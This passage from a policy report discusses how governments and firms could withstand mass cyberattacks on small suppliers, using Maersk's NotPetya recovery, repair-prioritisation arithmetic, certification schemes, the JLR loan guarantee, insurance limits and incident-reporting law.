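| 2 weeks | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 1 week | 3.1 | 6.2 | 9.6 |

With 500 repair teams, cutting the time per repair from five weeks to two helps more than doubling the number of teams does. A firm whose staff can work by hand may be able to resume deliveries before a team arrives.

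### How Maersk rebuilt its network

NotPetya entered Maersk's systems through tax software on one computer in Odessa, as Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021) report in *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study. Maersk's offices and ports shared a network with few internal barriers, so the damage spread around the world within minutes. Staff took about two hours to disconnect everything, and by then 17 of the company's 76 ports had stopped.

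Dividing Maersk's internal network into separate parts would have contained much of the damage. Its IT staff had planned and budgeted for this, but the company never did it because the work did not count towards the targets that determined IT executives' pay. A coating shop could divide its own network on a small scale by keeping the computer that runs its ovens off the network that receives email.

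Maersk had backups for most of its servers, but not for the roughly 150 domain controllers, which record who may use which system. Each controller held a copy of the same data, so one that failed could be restored from the others, but NotPetya wiped all the connected controllers at once. Only one survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken its office offline. The connection there was too slow to send the data, so employees flew the drive to Britain.

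Adam Banks, Maersk's former security chief, gives a slightly different account in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. He places the power cut in Lagos and estimates that the surviving copy saved up to four weeks. The backups Maersk did have were hard to use because their index was on an infected server. A firm therefore needs offline copies of its access records and backup index as well as its data, and it should practise restoring them.

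The accounts also disagree about how long the recovery took, partly because they measure different things. Maersk's chairman counted ten days to reinstall the servers, PCs and 2,500 applications, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Deloitte, which helped with the work, gives five weeks for all of Maersk's technology in *Delivering sustainable transformation*. Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months, and Banks puts it at three months.

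The date when cargo moved again mattered more to Maersk's customers than any of these. The affected ports were at a standstill for several days before staff began using paper records and taking orders through WhatsApp and private email. The staff were improvising, and a firm that had rehearsed could probably have switched sooner.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now wants operators of critical infrastructure to plan for disconnecting from business networks and outside companies during a conflict, as part of its CI Fortify initiative (American Hospital Association [AHA], 2026). TechInformed reports that operators should assume the internet, vendors and suppliers may be unreliable, and decide in advance which customers are critical and how much service they need. According to Cybersecurity Dive, operators should also be able to run in isolation for weeks to months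 and practise working manually.

A small manufacturer could apply the idea cheaply by printing its open orders and drawings every week and working from the printouts for one day a year. The exercise would also show which machines can't run without software. The firm needs a spare controller or a stock of finished parts for those machines.

### Sharing scarce repair teams

Maersk could call on help that a small firm could not. Banks says that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM reinforced an internal team of 2,000. That is hard to reconcile with two lower figures: Deloitte reports sending just over 130 of its own people, and Steinberg and colleagues say that the number at the recovery centre peaked at 600. But even 130 people is more than ten times the coating shop's entire staff.

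Maersk also borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had not hit, and taught sales staff to set up PCs so that specialists could do the harder work. One plan failed because no shop had enough USB sticks.

In a national campaign, few companies would lend engineers they might need the next day. Mutual aid is therefore most reliable between firms that are unlikely to fail together, such as firms in different countries that use different software. Large firms would also outbid small ones for commercial responders, even if an outage at a nine-person shop was holding up a whole industry.

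A government can hire some response teams in advance and reserve them for such shops. The European Union has a reserve of private responders, funded with €36 million over three years. If a five-week job cost €60,000, that would pay for about 200 jobs a year. The reference network would need about 9,100 a year if every working firm suffered one successful attack annually. A reserve of that size could help a few firms on which many others depend, but it could not keep up with a mass attack.

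Public agencies also have staffing problems. In September 2026, CISA still had hundreds of critical vacancies but was about to fill them (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Governments may get more from a limited number of specialists by having them write rebuilding instructions, stock clean computers and train ordinary employees to do the routine rebuilding work, as Maersk did with its sales staff.

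### Which firm to restore first

Suppose one team has to restore two firms. A coating shop needs one week's work, and its closure costs the shop and its customers £300,000 a week. A furniture factory needs five weeks' work, and its closure costs £500,000 a week. If the team starts with the factory because its closure costs more each week, the total loss is £4.3 million, compared with £3.3 million if the team starts with the shop.

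The rule is to divide each firm's weekly loss, including its customers' losses, by its repair time, and to start with the highest result. Here the shop scores 300,000 and the factory 100,000. Inventory can change the order, because a shop whose customers hold four weeks' supply can wait.

The rule fails when a product needs several stopped firms. Suppose ten products each depend on two stopped firms that nobody can replace, and the available teams can repair ten firms this month. Repairing one firm for each product would restore no products, while repairing both firms for five products would restore five. Teams should therefore repair all the firms one product needs before starting on another product. This seems unfair to the firms left waiting, but it restores more production.

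In the model by Majdandzic and colleagues, the order of repairs did not affect whether two collapsed networks revived. The order still affects how much production is lost during recovery and whether a capability returns within its stated time. Officials can apply these rules only if they know who supplies whom, so a supply map is as useful during a recovery as before an attack.

### A few critical firms or all of them

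Governments can concentrate protection on a few firms or spread it over many. In the reference network, no firm is critical on its own, so the number of protected firms matters. The table assumes that attackers can't stop a protected firm, that protected firms are scattered at random, and that outages last five weeks.

| Share of firms protected | Successful attacks a year on each unprotected working firm at collapse |
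| --- | --- |
| None | 1.9 |
| 25% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 4.7 |
| 75% | 17 |
| 85% | No collapse |

Choosing carefully which firms to protect reduces the number that need protection. If every customer had one protected supplier for each essential input, and that supplier could fill the whole order, only firms attacked directly would stop. Where firms come in pairs of rivals, this would require protecting one firm in each pair, or half the network. Requiring each buyer to have at least one well-protected supplier of every essential input might achieve more than slightly raising the standard of protection for all firms.

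Real networks also contain critical firms, like the 32 in Hungary, and an informed attacker would start with those. Suppose basic security measures cut the success rate of an attempt from 20 to 2 percent. A campaign that makes one attempt on each of 10,000 firms would then stop 200 firms instead of 2,000. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one critical firm would still have an 87 percent chance of success, if the attempts are independent.

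Strong protection for critical firms works better against an informed attacker, while wide basic protection works better against one who strikes at random. In a network like Hungary's, critical firms should get protection first in either case, because there are so few of them and a large random campaign might hit one. Besides protection against hacking, they need stocks of inputs or second suppliers in case an unprotected supplier stops delivering.

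### Basic security for small suppliers

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has a few basic protections, such as firewalls, prompt updates and access controls. DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026), a government bulletin, reports that 61,430 certificates were awarded in the year to 30 June 2026. Well over a million British businesses have employees, so fewer than one in twenty can hold a certificate. In the reference network, about 84 percent of firms would need to be protected to rule out a collapse, and an attack can still stop a firm that has a basic certificate.

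More than 140 businesses have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. Large buyers can reach small suppliers that no ministry has on a list. But the pledge has no enforcement mechanism (SC Media, *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up*, 2026).

The bulletin calls Cyber Essentials highly effective but reports no measured effect. The NCSC found that standard good practice would prevent nearly all the AI-driven attacks it has seen, which is indirect evidence for the scheme. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms would exaggerate the benefit, because careful firms are more likely to apply. A fairer test would offer free certification to randomly chosen suppliers and compare how many weeks of deliveries they lost with how many the other suppliers lost.

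The US Department of Defense goes further with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began writing into contracts in November 2025. Suppliers that handle basic contract information must meet 15 requirements, and those with more sensitive information must meet 110. The programme is meant to prevent theft of military information, so it is better suited to defending against espionage than attrition. A firm that guards its drawings perfectly may still be unable to work without its computers, and a coating shop that never receives protected information may not be covered at all.

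Strict requirements can also backfire. If the cost of certification drives one of a valve maker's two spring suppliers out of defence work, the valve maker loses its backup permanently. For small suppliers of parts that few others make, a government might do better to pay for the improvements than to exclude firms that can't afford them.

### Defensive AI and access to strong models

AI can also find flaws for software makers to fix, but small firms tend to benefit last. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 flaws in a program and the maker immediately issues fixes for all of them. After five months, a firm that installs half of its outstanding fixes each month still lacks about 30, while a firm that installs a tenth each month still lacks about 590. Attackers can study the published fixes to learn where the flaws are.

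Automatic updates would help a firm that is slow to install fixes more than a better flaw-finding model would. So would an outside IT provider that uses AI to check and update the systems of hundreds of small firms. However, that provider would become a shared point of failure, as the Kaseya attack showed, so it needs tight limits on how many customers one account can reach. Some old machine controllers will never receive a fix because their maker has closed, so firms can only isolate or replace those machines.

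AI companies can give defenders a head start by limiting who may use their strongest models for hacking. They can offer the models' hacking abilities first to software makers and security teams, refuse suspicious requests, and watch for one customer attacking many targets. An attrition campaign that made thousands of attempts a week through a commercial service would be conspicuous.

The main objection is that attackers can switch to open-weight models, which AISI found to be only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. How much that delay helps depends on how defenders use it, as the two firms with different update habits show. The delay may also be shorter for a state that can build or steal a strong model.

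Limits on access to AI models can harm defenders too. If only large companies pass the checks, a small firm's IT provider may have weaker tools than the people attacking its customers. Open models at least let that provider test a customer's network without sending the details to anyone else. AI companies that restrict access should therefore include IT providers for small suppliers among the first users, and monitor for misuse.

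### Who pays

Firms spend too little on protection because much of the benefit goes to their customers. Governments can correct this beforehand with subsidies or rules, or they can help after an attack, as Britain did for Jaguar Land Rover in 2025.

The UK government guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan to Jaguar Land Rover, repayable over five years, through its export credit agency, UK Export Finance. The responsible minister acknowledged that the support fell outside the agency's normal underwriting criteria (McDonald, *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability*, 2025). Ministers had to instruct the agency to provide it (UK Government, *Government supports Jaguar Land Rover through provision of a guarantee*, 2025). Parliament did not get its usual 14 sitting days to consider the liability, because suppliers needed help urgently.

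The guaranteed loan went to the carmaker, JLR, although small suppliers were the most likely to run out of cash. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), the business secretary, Peter Kyle, argued that this was faster than supporting lower-tier suppliers through the British Business Bank. JLR decided when to draw the money and ran its own financing scheme for qualifying suppliers. According to a parliamentary exchange on Westminster Brief, small businesses began to receive support through the scheme, but the minister conceded that more work was needed. A government with a supplier list and a tested payment scheme ready could help small suppliers directly.

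Jamie MacColl of the think tank RUSI warned of moral hazard, in which firms take more risk when others bear part of the loss. In RUSI's *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025), MacColl worries that companies might now see no need for cyber insurance or better security.

Suppose a precaution costs £3 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a £200 million loss from 5 to 3 percent. It prevents an average of £4 million in losses a year, so it is worth buying. But if the firm expects the state to bear 40 percent of any loss, the precaution saves the firm only £2.4 million a year, and the firm will not buy it.

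A loan guarantee is a much smaller subsidy than that, because the borrower still has to repay. If it lowered the interest rate by two percentage points and JLR repaid the loan evenly, it would save the company about £75 million. JLR itself lost more than £950 million, so the saving would cover less than 8 percent of its loss. The moral hazard would grow if large companies came to expect rescue on easier terms. Governments could reduce it by offering guarantees in advance, for a fee, to firms that keep offline backups and help their suppliers do the same.

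Insurance can reward good security with lower premiums, but it is poorly suited to mass attacks. Suppose an insurer covers the 10,000 firms of the reference network, and each firm has a 2 percent chance per year of making a £100,000 claim. The insurer expects to pay £20 million a year and will rarely pay more than £25 million. An attack rate at the collapse threshold would produce about 16,250 claims a year, costing over £1.6 billion.

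Insurers limit this exposure with caps and exclusions. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function. That description closely matches the loss of a national capability, so private insurance may not cover the case that matters here. Only a government could cover such losses, and it would need to decide the terms before an attack.

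### What firms have to report

Defenders can recognise an attrition campaign made up of separate attacks on small firms only if somebody sees enough of the attacks together. CISA introduced a more detailed incident form in November 2026 partly for this purpose, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). But only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA at that point.

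A 2022 law, CIRCIA, will extend the duty to critical infrastructure organisations, which will have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. The final rule missed its October 2025 deadline and was still under White House review on 10 November 2026. Meanwhile, infrastructure associations were urging Congress to renew for ten years a separate law on sharing threat information, as Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*.

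Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was also still before Parliament in early December, and the House of Lords was due to consider it again on the 7th. Its main reporting duties, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), are a first notice within 24 hours, a full report within 72, and warnings to affected customers from data centres and providers of digital and managed IT services. Firms would have to report some serious intrusions before any service stopped. A government amendment of 19 October would help officials learn how AI security incidents occur, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

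A House of Lords committee considers the bill's scope too limited, as Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The Cabinet Office said it would review the committee's report carefully. When presenting the bill to Parliament earlier, the government said it regulates only where it must, to protect the most essential services (Westminster Brief). Limiting the scope is a reasonable way to spare small firms paperwork, but officials would learn of few of the firms hit in a mass attack. If only 5 percent of victims had to report, and attackers stopped 313 firms a week in the reference network, officials would hear of about 16.

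European law has a similar gap. The NIS2 directive requires organisations in listed sectors to manage cyber risks, including those from their direct suppliers, but it generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for putting it into national law. DORA, a separate regulation for finance, deals more directly with shared causes of failure. Under it, European supervisors named 19 technology providers as critical in November 2025 and now oversee them. But it does not cover a specialist vendor whose software runs the ovens in every coating shop.

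A short voluntary report could fill part of the gap. A small firm would need to state only which product it makes, when it stopped delivering and when it expects to resume. An agency could then count overlapping outages, spot competitors that had failed at the same time and send a repair team before customers' stocks ran out. Firms would have a reason to report if doing so gave them a place in the repair queue.
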